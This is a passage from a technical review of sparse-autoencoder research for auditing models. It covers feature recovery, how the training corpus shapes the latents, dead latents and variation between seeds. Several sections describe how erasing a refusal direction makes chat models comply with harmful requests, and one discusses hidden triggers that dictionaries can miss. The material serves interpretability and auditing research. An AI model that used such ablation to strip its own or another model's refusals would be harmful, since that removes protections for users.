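Training may not find the dictionary that the allocation model predicts. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs with an L1 penalty on 256 features in 64 dimensions. The experiment varied the penalty, the dictionary size and the share of features that were nested, meaning that one occurred only alongside another. Theory for the simpler case of two nested features predicts that the best dictionary has one latent for the broader feature and one for the two combined.

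None of the 200 dictionaries recovered all 256 features, and none contained a latent that combined two features as the theory describes. Even in the best of the ten settings, only 3.6% of features on average had a distinct latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. The dictionaries still achieved nearly perfect reconstruction by using far too many latents. Depending on the setting, an average of 75 to 123 latents fired per activation, while the average number of features present was at most 8. With more active latents than dimensions, a dictionary can reconstruct most vectors without finding the directions that produced them.

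Longer training did not help. In one setting, Plascencia doubled the number of updates for 20 dictionaries, and the typical feature's best cosine similarity rose only from 0.727 to 0.729. Another 3,300 dictionaries, trained on small batches as is usual in practice, also failed to recover the full list. (A third of them had only 128 latents and could not have done so.)

Rarity cannot be the main cause of the failures, because the dictionaries also failed when all the features were independent and each occurred in one activation in 32. The experiment is weaker evidence about how nesting affects recovery, because nesting a feature also made it 32 times rarer.

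The results give reason not to treat the allocation model as a forecast, but they do not prove that training missed the optimum of its own loss. As Plascencia points out, the theory concerns two features and assumes the best possible latent values for each activation, whereas an SAE has to calculate those values with a simple encoder. The failure also isn't universal, since Korznikov and colleagues' TopK dictionary recovered nearly all of 3,200 equally frequent features when it had the right number of active latents.

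### No test of the sampling rule

None of these experiments varied the dictionary's sampling rule or gave some activations more weight than others. The closest is Korznikov and colleagues' comparison of equal and unequal frequencies, because oversampling rare features is meant to make frequencies more equal. For TopK, the rise from 43% to 99.9% suggests that oversampling could help a lot. For BatchTopK, it may not help until another problem is solved.

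Actual oversampling would probably achieve less than this comparison suggests, because each activation contains many features. In SynthSAEBench, if features fired independently, at least 87% of activations would contain some feature from the rarest quarter, so drawing all of those activations more often would change almost nothing. A better test would choose about 20 rare features, draw the activations that contain any of them ten times as often, and compare how well the dictionary recovers those features with and without importance weights. A standard SynthSAEBench dictionary trains in 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU, so the test would be quick to run.

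The Sampled-SAE in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) scores the latents in each batch and lets only the highest-scoring ones compete to fire. Despite the method's name, the activations stay the same, so it doesn't test how selecting them affects which features the dictionary finds. The researchers created synthetic features that differed in both frequency and size, but training was unstable and they did not report how many features of each kind the dictionary recovered. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ways of selecting activations, but only for real language models, where there is no list of true features.

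### Differences from real networks

Synthetic features are simpler than real ones. In SynthSAEBench, every feature is a single straight direction, so none can take up many latents the way a circular feature, such as the days of the week, might. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they overlap and correlate, so they had to guess these settings. They treat passing the benchmark as a minimum requirement, because an SAE design that fails when its assumptions hold exactly is unlikely to succeed on a real model.

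The standard benchmark is also poorly suited to studying weighting by norm or output relevance. Its activations have an average norm of 28 with a standard deviation of 5, so it has nothing like the high-norm first-token activations in GPT-2 small. It also has no network that processes the activations further, so there is no output for measuring their relevance.

Some findings from synthetic data carry over to language models, though the size of an advantage can change a great deal. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, have good latents but poor reconstruction in both settings. Vafaii and colleagues also tested BeFOND on activations from Gemma 2, using dictionaries of 524,288 latents. When a classifier could use only one latent, its average accuracy over 113 tasks was 78.9% with BeFOND and 77.4% with a Matryoshka SAE. BeFOND had a larger lead in a test of changing one attribute of a concept without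 disturbing others, where it scored 0.83 and BatchTopK scored 0.75. Neither test sorts features by frequency, so they don't show whether BeFOND keeps its advantage on rare features.

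## Experiments that change the training corpus

Researchers can count the features that a dictionary misses if the data is synthetic. For a real network, they have to either pick concepts that the model clearly represents and check whether the dictionary has a latent for each one, or train dictionaries on different data and compare the results. Changing the corpus is a coarse way to change the sampling, because anything outside the corpus is never sampled.

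### Concept frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. To check whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, they gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and noted the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. The model then wrote an explanation of what each latent fires on, and a person judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept, so a latent for mid-twentieth-century physicists such as Feynman didn't count.

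Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in their largest dictionary.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested how a concept's frequency affects whether it gets a latent. It took 100 to 200 each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and counted how often their names appeared in text resembling the training data. Elements with many mentions almost always had a latent, while those with few or none did not. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was slightly below one mention per 12 million tokens. When frequency was rescaled by the number of live latents, the curves showing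 how the chance of having a latent rose with frequency were nearly the same for all three dictionaries.

This is the source of the estimate that a dictionary needs a billion latents to represent a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The estimate also fits the allocation model. If the $n$-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $1/n$ (Zipf's law), then the rarest concept in a dictionary of $N$ latents has a frequency proportional to $1/N$. Templeton and colleagues mention Zipf's law only as a speculative explanation.

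Some of the extra latents in the larger dictionaries split concepts that the smallest dictionary already covered. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no apparent counterpart in the smallest.

The reconstruction may still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A dictionary can also learn features that respond to a type of input missing from its training corpus. These dictionaries were trained only on text, but many of their latents fired on both text about a thing and pictures of it.

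Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether the dictionaries' training text or Claude 3 Sonnet's affected which features the dictionaries found, because the two closely resembled each other. A rarely mentioned chemical element might lack a latent because it seldom appeared in the dictionary's training text, or because the model had learned little about it.

### A rare colour in bird photographs

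In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a dictionary for images. They used CUB, a collection of bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as bill shape or belly colour. Each photograph supplied one activation, the summary vector from a vision model. For each attribute, a search procedure chose the latent whose firing best matched the labels, set aside the photographs that latent accounted for, and repeated the search on the rest, choosing at most three latents.

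In a dictionary of 256 latents, the four photographs that most strongly activated the chosen latents all had the right attribute for cone-shaped bills and for brown upperparts, but none did for purple underparts. Klotz and colleagues attribute this failure to how few birds in the collection have purple underparts.

That is plausible, but it is one example, and they did not test whether more photographs of purple birds would have helped. The dictionary also had fewer latents than there were attributes, so not every attribute could have its own latent. Making the dictionary larger did not reliably fix this on such a small dataset. With BatchTopK, latents matched attributes best at 512 latents, and the reconstruction error on test photographs rose as the dictionary grew.

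A corpus can also tie an object to its background. In a collection of everyday photographs, for example, the latent that best matched the label "sports ball" fired most strongly on four tennis scenes, one of which had no visible ball. An auditor who trusted the label would think the latent represented the ball rather than the setting. Klotz and colleagues also suspect that some latents in their dictionaries matched no label because they represent backgrounds. CUB's attributes describe only the birds, so its labels could not confirm a latent for water.

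### Refusal in dictionaries trained on general text and on conversations

Researchers can separate the effect of the dictionary's training data from that of the model's by keeping the model fixed and changing only the dictionary's corpus. Refusal is a good test case because a single direction in a chat model's activations can largely control it. Erasing that direction makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Researchers find the direction by averaging the activations at the end of harmful instructions and subtracting the average for harmless ones.

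In 2024, researchers used this direction to compare two corpora on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They trained one dictionary on the Pile, a large collection of general text, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Both had 32,768 latents, used the same layer and settings, and trained on 400 million tokens. The researchers also wrapped the Pile text in the model's chat format, so differences in format could not explain the results.

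| Training text | Test text | Average latents firing | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Conversations | 57 | 81.2% |
| General text | Conversations | 75 | 75.4% |
| Conversations | General text | 71 | 74.2% |
| General text | General text | 63 | 80.8% |

Each dictionary explained about six or seven percentage points more variance on its own kind of text than the other one did. To test refusal specifically, the researchers reconstructed activations from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted the averages. The decoder's offset cancels, leaving

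$$\hat{r} = \sum_j \left(\bar{z}_j^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{z}_j^{\,\text{harmless}}\right) d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of latent $j$ and $\bar{z}_j$ is its average value on each kind of instruction. The dictionary trained on conversations produced a direction $\hat{r}$ much closer to the true refusal direction. The researchers then ranked the latents by their contribution to this sum and tried to rebuild the true direction from the top few. The dictionary trained on general text needed more than 32 latents to do better than a single latent from the other dictionary.

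The latents in the dictionary trained on conversations were also easier to interpret. The two with the largest contributions fired at the end of harmful requests, and the third fired at the end of harmless ones. In the other dictionary, the top latent often fired at the end of the assistant's replies, and the second fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

For the steering test, the researchers took the latent from each dictionary that was most closely aligned with the refusal direction. They removed each latent's direction in turn from the model's activations at every layer and token, and gave the model 100 harmful instructions. Removing the latent learned from conversations prevented more refusals than removing the one learned from general text, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. The latent from general text seemed to represent harm more broadly,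 because it often fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists".

The researchers suggest that general text often mentions harmful things but rarely contains harmful instructions, so a dictionary with limited capacity gains little from a separate latent for those instructions. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the dictionary's corpus, which partly answers the question that Templeton and colleagues left open.

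The type of text in the corpus mattered more than whether the model had been through chat training or how many tokens the dictionary was trained on. A dictionary trained on the base model's activations from conversations reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations from general text. A dictionary trained on 100 million tokens of users' instructions also reconstructed it better than the one trained on 400 million tokens of general text.

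The experiment used one small model, an older SAE design with an L1 penalty, and only one dictionary per corpus. A much wider dictionary trained on general text might also have found a clean refusal latent. Still, the gap is large enough that the corpus probably made some difference.

A dictionary can gain latents on a subject without a change of the whole corpus. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that adding synthetic text about bioweapons to a general corpus, a form of uncorrected oversampling, gave a dictionary more latents on that subject.

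### Feature drift between base and chat models

New text does not necessarily reveal features that an older dictionary could not represent. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that chat training creates few new features and mostly changes when existing ones are active, which they call feature drift. They trained TopK dictionaries with 65,536 latents on three layers of each of six base models, using 2 billion tokens of general text, and then applied them to the models' chat versions.

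The unexplained variance rose by about 5 percentage points when the base models processed conversations instead of general text, and by another 2 to 3 points when the chat models replaced the base models. Changing the text mattered more than changing the model, as in the refusal experiment. Dictionaries trained on the chat models' own activations from conversations did about 9 points better than the transferred ones. The Qwen2.5 models showed little difference, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the many conversations in their base training.

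They also gave both versions of each model identical text and looked at tokens where the two activations differed substantially. On these tokens, the dictionary's squared error in reconstructing the chat activation was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations. Between 10% and 50% of the latents that fired for either version fired for both. The dictionaries therefore captured much of the change with different latents.

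Galichin and colleagues tested refusal on Gemma 2 2B. They picked the latents whose values rose most on harmful instructions in the chat model and combined them to approximate the refusal direction. With 64 latents, the combined direction had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction. Erasing the combined direction reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as did erasing the refusal direction itself. When they picked 64 latents using the base model's activations instead, only 5 were the same, the similarity was 0.34, and about 70% of responses remained safe after erasure.

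A dictionary trained only on a base model's activations on general text therefore contained latents that could be combined to control refusal. But Galichin and colleagues used the true refusal direction to fit the combination, and an auditor who didn't know that direction would have had trouble finding refusal in the dictionary. The top latent alone had a similarity of only 0.10 to the refusal direction, and even the best combination left about three-quarters of the direction's squared length unexplained, so refusal still counts as a missing feature in that dictionary.

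The two refusal experiments are compatible, although they used different models and SAE designs. General text may be enough for a dictionary to learn the parts of a feature, while a corpus in which the feature is common makes it worth using a single latent for the whole feature.

### Retrieving more text on one subject

An auditor may have only a few examples of the subject they suspect. Muhamed and colleagues used 9,200 tokens from physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text from OpenWebText, a general web corpus. They then continued training a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma 2B on the retrieved text. The dictionary had originally been trained on OpenWebText, so retrieval added no new source of data. It raised the inclusion probability of physics text and cut that of most other text to zero, so the experiment tests a sampling rule fairly directly.

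They compared several ways to retrieve the text. One matched text by shared words, and another compared numerical representations of meaning. A third took the candidates from either search and ranked them by influence, which is the dot product between the gradient of the dictionary's loss on a candidate and the gradient on the original physics examples. A positive product means that a small training step on the candidate should also lower the loss on those examples.

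The researchers evaluated the dictionaries by replacing the model's activations with reconstructions and measuring how well the model still predicted physics text. At equal sparsity, every retrieval method did better than continued training on all of OpenWebText. Ranking by gradients worked best, but only slightly better than searching by meaning. Searching by shared words did reasonably well on physics papers but much worse on physics instructions, which cover similar material in a different format.

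Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether the specialised dictionary covered rarer concepts. For each latent, they listed the ten tokens that its direction promotes most strongly in the model's output. They then grouped the tokens in the physics papers by frequency and calculated the share of each group that appeared on at least one list. The dictionary trained on text retrieved by meaning covered a much larger share of the rare tokens than the one trained on all of OpenWebText, and many of the additional tokens were physics terms. This is good evidence that the sampling rule changed what the latents represent, but it measures concepts only indirectly, because a latent can promote a physics term without firing reliably when the corresponding concept is present.

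### What the tilted loss gains and costs

Even in a physics corpus, common concepts have more influence on the average loss than rare ones. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried their tilted loss. Differentiating it shows why badly reconstructed activations get more weight:

$$\nabla \tilde{L} = \sum_i w_i\,\nabla L(x_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\,tL(x_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\,tL(x_j)}}$$

Differentiating the logarithm puts the sum of exponentials in the denominator, and differentiating each exponential produces a factor of $t$, which cancels the $1/t$ in the original formula.

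In one experiment, Muhamed and colleagues set $t$ to a billion and used batches of 64, so in practice only the worst-reconstructed activation in each batch affected the update. Suppose that one activation in 10,000 has a rare feature and that the dictionary always reconstructs such activations worse than the others. About 0.64% of batches contain one of these activations, and it determines the update in those batches. These activations' share of the total weight therefore rises from 0.01% to 0.64%. Their share can grow by at most a factor of 64, the batch size, and it grows less once other activations have larger errors.

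That experiment used dictionaries of only 64 latents, trained on a tiny model of children's stories. The tilt reduced the largest errors on rare tokens and made the errors on those tokens more even. The latents also pointed in more varied directions, and explaining their variation took 40 principal components instead of 21.

In the physics experiment, a stronger tilt increased the proportion of rare tokens among those that the latents promoted. Because Muhamed and colleagues scaled each dictionary's total to one for this comparison, it does not show how many more rare tokens the dictionary covered.

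The tilt slightly raised the average reconstruction error in the small experiment. Muhamed and colleagues warn that a strong tilt can slow convergence and make training numerically unstable, and that it can produce many inactive latents when very few or very many latents fire per token. The tilt also makes latents broader. In the physics experiment, explanations of the broader latents better predicted when they would fire, but broad latents offer less precise control over the model. Muhamed and colleagues used the specialised dictionaries without a tilt for their test on gender cues in a classifier.

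The tilt can also favour the wrong activations. A few activations with unusually large norms have large squared errors, so at a high tilt they could receive nearly all the weight, leaving little for a rare feature of ordinary size.

### When the corpus is too narrow

A specialised corpus can be too narrow even for its own subject. When Muhamed and colleagues trained repeatedly on the original physics examples, results improved on physics papers but got worse on physics instructions. They suggest that the dictionary had overfitted to the format of the papers.

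In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. At the same sparsity, these dictionaries explained 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope's general-purpose dictionaries, which had trained on at least 4 billion tokens. The medical dictionaries included latents for infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations, while examples from Gemma Scope included latents for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an".

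O'Neill and colleagues also found that a linear function of the activation predicted less of the error left by their domain-specific dictionaries than of the error left by Gemma Scope. They take this as a sign that fewer simple directions were left to learn, and conclude that a domain-specific dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires.

The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic experiment, dictionaries that explained the same share of the variance recovered very different numbers of features. The medical corpus was also narrow in format, with about 94% of its examples coming from one collection of entrance-exam questions. If a hospital's model relied on the layout of one clinic's notes, a dictionary trained on exam questions could have excellent medical latents but none for that shortcut, because the questions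 contain no such notes.

*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) uses a better test of narrowness. It trains dictionaries to interpret models that match medical questions to documents, using one medical collection for training and five others for testing. This can show whether latents depend on quirks of the training collection, but not whether the dictionary has lost features from outside medicine.

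Comparisons of whole dictionaries suggest that the corpus affects a large share of the latents. In *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a forum post about GPT-2 small, only 6% of latents had a close match when one dictionary was trained on simple children's stories and the other on RedPajama, a broad general corpus. The figure was 29% for RedPajama and the Pile, another broad corpus. In dictionaries of 12,288 latents, about 55% matched when only the random seed changed. An unmatched latent does not prove that the other dictionary lacks the feature, because the two may divide it differently. But the differences between corpora were clearly larger than those between seeds.

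For an auditor who doesn't know what to look for, a general corpus with extra text on suspicious subjects is safer than a specialised corpus alone. In the refusal experiment, the dictionary trained on conversations explained less of the variance in general text than the general-purpose dictionary did. A shortcut that the auditor doesn't suspect could be in the variance it missed.

### Text written by the model itself

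An auditor can have the model write the training corpus instead of choosing an existing one. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) gave models only the start-of-text marker and let them continue freely, collecting about 100 million tokens from most of them. They hoped to avoid text that a model doesn't understand well, because such text might lead a dictionary to learn quirks of the corpus instead of the model's own features.

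Cho and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on the models' own text with dictionaries trained on web text, and the results were mixed. When a classifier used the reconstructed activations for tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, the dictionaries trained on the models' own text did best in 12 of 18 comparisons. In five of seven models, they also had a smaller share of "fake features", the researchers' term for latents that fire on more than 10% of random token sequences. But their latents were less consistent between random seeds in nine of ten comparisons.

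None of these measures counts missing features, and the generated texts began with a narrow range of tokens. Every collection contained at least 93% of the model's vocabulary, but for Gemma 2B only 0.4% of the vocabulary ever appeared as the first token, and even for GPT-2 small the figure was 21%. Cho and colleagues think this lack of variety may explain why web text gave more consistent latents, and suggest sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common.

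Free generation draws each text with the probability the model assigns to it, so anything the model rarely writes is also rare in the corpus. This is a particular problem for hidden triggers, because a model can respond strongly to a phrase it almost never produces. If a dictionary is trained on the model's own text, that phrase might be missing from its training data.

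## Dead latents, random seeds and data budgets

Dictionaries trained on the same activations can still differ. Training starts from random weights and can leave many latents unused. A comparison of two corpora or sampling rules is therefore convincing only if the resulting dictionaries differ by more than chance alone would produce.

### How a latent dies

Take the basic SAE with an L1 penalty, and let latent $j$ have encoder vector $w_j$, decoder direction $d_j$ and value $z_j$. When the latent fires, the gradients of the loss on one activation are

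$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d_j} = -2\,z_j\,(x-\hat{x}), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \left[\lambda - 2\,d_j\cdot(x-\hat{x})\right](x-b_{pre})$$

When a latent doesn't fire, the gradients of its encoder and decoder weights are both zero. A latent that doesn't fire on any input therefore stays dead unless a shared parameter, such as the offset $b_{pre}$, changes enough to make it fire again.

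The bracket shows how the L1 penalty can kill a latent. If the latent's direction explains little of the remaining error, the bracket is positive, and each firing lowers the latent's value by changing $w_j$. A latent with a random starting direction can therefore stop firing before its direction becomes useful. TopK has no such penalty, but a latent still dies if it is never among the $k$ largest.

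Researchers can only check a finite number of activations, so the number of latents they count as dead depends on how many they check. If a latent fires independently with probability $p$ on each activation, the chance that it never fires on $n$ activations is about $e^{-pn}$.

| Window (activations) | Chance of counting as dead, if it fires once per million | Chance of counting as dead, if it fires once per 12 million |
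|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% | 92% |
| 2 million | 14% | 85% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 43% |
| 102 million | about 0 | 0.02% |

All four windows come from published work. Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues used 10 million tokens. A concept mentioned once per 12 million tokens had roughly an even chance of having a latent in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary. Even a perfect latent for such a concept would not fire in a 10-million-token window 43% of the time, and would be counted as dead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used one million samples for their synthetic data and found that many of the "dead" latents still fired occasionally.

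A short window can also do damage during training. If the program restarts every latent it counts as dead, it may erase one that had just begun to represent a rare feature.

### How many latents die

In Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, roughly 2%, 35% and 65% were dead at the end of training. The largest dictionary had eight times as many latents as the middle one, but only about four times as many live ones. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without preventive measures, but only 7% were dead in their dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4.

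### Restarting dead latents

Anthropic researchers introduced a remedy called resampling in 2023. At four points in training, they identified the latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 102 million activations. They then calculated the loss on 819,200 random activations and drew one activation for each dead latent, with probability proportional to the square of the activation's loss. The drawn activation, scaled to length one, became the latent's new decoder direction. The latent's new encoder vector pointed the same way but was a fifth as long as the average encoder vector of the live latents, so that the latent would at first fire weakly and only on similar activations.

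Resampling is therefore a form of weighted sampling. Suppose that one activation in 10,000 carries a feature the dictionary has missed and has five times the usual loss. Each such activation is 25 times as likely to be drawn as an ordinary one, so about 25 of every 10,000 dead latents would restart at one of them, compared with one under uniform sampling. Training then continues with the ordinary loss, so the weighting affects where latents restart but not the average loss that training minimises.

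The weighting can also select long activations too often, because at equal relative error, an activation ten times as long as another is 10,000 times as likely to be drawn. A restarted latent begins as a copy of a whole activation, which usually mixes several features. The researchers found that resampling produced more latents that were probably interpretable and lowered the total loss, but it caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training diverged if they resampled too often.

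### Training dead latents on the error

Later remedies give dead latents a gradient of their own. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2024) described one called ghost gradients, which treats a latent as dead after two million samples without activating. This method runs the dead latents alone, replacing ReLU with an exponential function, which gives each one a positive value and a gradient. It scales their combined output to half the length of the reconstruction error and adds a loss for the distance between that output and the error. The method often left no dead latents, but it roughly doubled the computation.

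Anthropic reported in February that ghost gradients helped greatly in one-layer models but made little difference in larger ones. In March, Anthropic wrote that other improvements to training had made several earlier remedies unnecessary. A later recipe in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series of interpretability research, uses neither resampling nor ghost gradients and leaves less than 1% of latents dead. It raises the sparsity penalty from zero over the first 5% of training, which gives latents time to learn a direction.

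Gao and colleagues use a similar auxiliary loss, AuxK. With $e = x - \hat{x}$ as the reconstruction error, they let the dead latents with the largest values, typically 512 of them, produce an estimate $\hat{e}$ of that error. The full loss is

$$L + \alpha\,\|e-\hat{e}\|_2^2$$

where $\alpha$ is typically 1/32. AuxK adds only about 10% to the computation. Gao and colleagues rescale the auxiliary error separately for each token, so a badly reconstructed activation doesn't dominate it in the way that it dominates resampling. They also start each encoder vector parallel to its decoder direction, and they credit the low number of dead latents to the combination.

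Other researchers have found large effects from AuxK. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), 61–83% of latents were dead in standard SAEs on three layers of Qwen3 8B without AuxK, and almost none were dead with it. In *Explanations that Transfer*, AuxK cut the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 in dictionaries of 9,216 latents. But the 95% confidence interval for the average of 38 was ±116 over three seeds, so the number must have varied a lot between runs.

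### Why over 70% can die despite the auxiliary loss

AuxK doesn't prevent dead latents on every model. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained identical SAEs with the same auxiliary loss on many models. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, while 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Death rates also tended to be higher in vision models than in language models, which matters when auditing an image classifier.

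The cause is a large offset that all activations share. Let $\mu$ be the average activation. Before training, when the biases are zero, the input to latent $j$ is

$$w_j\cdot x = w_j\cdot\mu + w_j\cdot(x-\mu)$$

The first term is the same for every activation. If it is strongly negative, no activation can make the latent fire.

Simon and colleagues measure the offset by $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. For random encoder vectors, the constant term varies between latents about $\gamma$ times as much as the second term varies between activations. Among $N$ activations, the second term's largest value is about $C$ standard deviations, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share of latents whose input is always negative is therefore

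$$P = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

The share of dead latents also depends on the window, through $N$. At $\gamma = 2$, the same untrained dictionary has 6% dead latents over 1,000 activations, 1.7% over 100,000 and 0.5% over 10 million.

TopK worsens the problem because it selects the $k$ latents best aligned with $\mu$ on almost every activation. For 8,192 latents with 64 active, Simon and colleagues' approximation predicts that 98% of latents are dead at $\gamma = 15$, roughly the value for AlphaFold3. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial death rate was 0.89 for deaths through TopK and 0.82 for deaths through ReLU.

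Latents that are dead only because TopK doesn't select them usually recover, because the selected latents' activations shrink during training. Latents with negative inputs recover only once the SAE's bias has learned the offset. In synthetic data with $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. AuxK can't directly help latents with negative inputs, because it applies ReLU to their values, which gives them no gradient. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) avoids this by using a leaky ReLU in the auxiliary loss, which lets negative values through. In a small synthetic check, this restored the missing gradients.

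To prevent dead latents, Simon and colleagues propose setting the bias to the centre of the activations before training. In one layer of ESM3, a protein model, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training, 25% with AuxK, and almost none with the centred start. A centred dictionary of 2,048 latents also captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one of 8,192 captured 73.

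Centring left 58% of latents dead on the genomic model Evo1, where four directions contain 99% of the variance. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction revived them. Unlike centring, this rescaling can change which features the dictionary tends to learn, because errors in directions that had little variance now count for much more.

### Unused capacity and missing content

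Dead latents are unused capacity, so they can contribute to missing features. In Templeton and colleagues' experiment, the frequency at which a concept was likely to get a latent fell as the number of live latents rose. If that pattern held, reviving every dead latent in their largest dictionary would have lowered this threshold from about one mention in 12 million tokens to about one in 34 million.

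But spare latents are not enough to capture a feature. The same dictionary had no latent for about 40% of London boroughs, even though nearly 22 million of its latents were dead. Reducing the share of dead latents doesn't guarantee better coverage either. When Simon and colleagues normalised each ESM3 activation separately, that share fell from about 75% to 20%, but the dictionary captured fewer biological concepts.

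Conversely, a dictionary with many dead latents can miss few features, for instance if it is larger than it needs to be. In Vafaii and colleagues' synthetic experiment, the mean-field dictionaries had more dead latents than those with an L1 penalty but detected the rarest features much better.

Structure in the reconstruction error is a more direct sign that a dictionary is missing features, because any feature it misses entirely stays in the error. O'Neill and colleagues relied on this when they measured how much of the error a linear function of the activation could predict. But the error can also have structure when no feature is missing. For example, if a dictionary had every correct direction but its reconstructions were all 10% too short, a linear function could predict the whole error.

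### Latents that are almost dead

A latent can also fire occasionally without representing anything useful. Neel Nanda found an extreme case when he repeated Anthropic's 2023 experiments on a one-layer language model. None of his latents were dead, but about 60% fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and those he looked at had no clear meaning. Nearly all of these rare latents had nearly the same encoder direction, but their decoder directions had almost nothing in common. Of the encoder vectors, 97.5% had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average, and a single input activated 95% of the group.

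Anthropic's February note offers an explanation. The rare latents had probably never learned a useful decoder direction, so the L1 penalty kept pushing their values down. Some of the model's neurons were weakly active on all text, which gave the encoder a nearly constant input. Negative weights on that input act like an extra negative bias, so all of these latents drifted in the same direction.

That dictionary had no dead latents, although more than half of its latents did almost nothing. Deleting every rare latent would be risky, since a useful latent for a hidden trigger might be just as rare. An auditor can first check whether a rare latent shares the group's encoder direction and then look at the inputs that activate it.

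### Variation between random seeds

The direction shared by Nanda's rare latents was nearly the same when he retrained with a different random seed, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 between the average directions from the two runs. A direction that recurs across seeds is therefore not necessarily a feature of the model.

More often, the latents themselves don't recur. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different latents. In the comparison of corpora on GPT-2 small, changing only the seed left nearly half of the latents without a close match, so not all of the mismatch between SAEs trained on different corpora is due to the data.

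*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reviews later work reporting that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small groups of dimensions that recur from seed to seed. Different dictionaries may divide the same space along different directions. This is partly reassuring, because a property without its own latent in one dictionary may still be present as a combination of several latents. But a small contribution to reconstruction isn't enough reason for an auditor to dismiss unstable latents, since a good latent for a rare shortcut also contributes little.

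### How much data a dictionary needs

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* measures how the amount of training data affects reconstruction and individual latents. The researchers trained four SAE designs on three language models, using random samples of 5, 25 or 50 million activations, and compared each dictionary with one trained on 500 million. They matched latents one to one twice, first by encoder direction and then by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and both cosine similarities were above 0.7.

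| Activations | Shared latents, BatchTopK | Shared latents, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

These figures are for Gemma 2 2B. Reconstruction levelled off much earlier. The researchers scored it on a scale where 1 means the model predicts text as well from reconstructions as from its own activations. With BatchTopK, the 5-million dictionaries scored on average 0.007 below the full ones, and the 50-million dictionaries 0.002 below. A dictionary whose training stopped when reconstruction levelled off would still have mostly different latents from one trained on more data.

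A looser criterion, which required only that both methods choose the same partner, gave 67% for BatchTopK at 5 million activations. Such pairs can have little in common. In one example from a ReLU dictionary, a latent that fired on the word "average" was paired with one for mathematical formatting.

The match rates need a baseline from two dictionaries that both train on 500 million activations but start from different seeds. Without it, one can't tell how much of the shortfall is due to the amount of data. The dictionaries may also have shared their starting weights. In two of the paper's three example pairs, both members of the pair have the same position in their dictionaries, which would be very unlikely with independent starts. If the starting weights were shared, dictionaries with independent seeds would probably match less well.

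The number of updates may also have differed. The paper describes the optimisation steps as fixed, but also says that training used each selected activation once. At a batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches, while 500 million fill about 244,000. If training on smaller datasets took fewer steps, the match rates reflect both shorter training and less data.

### A sampling rule that favours distant activations

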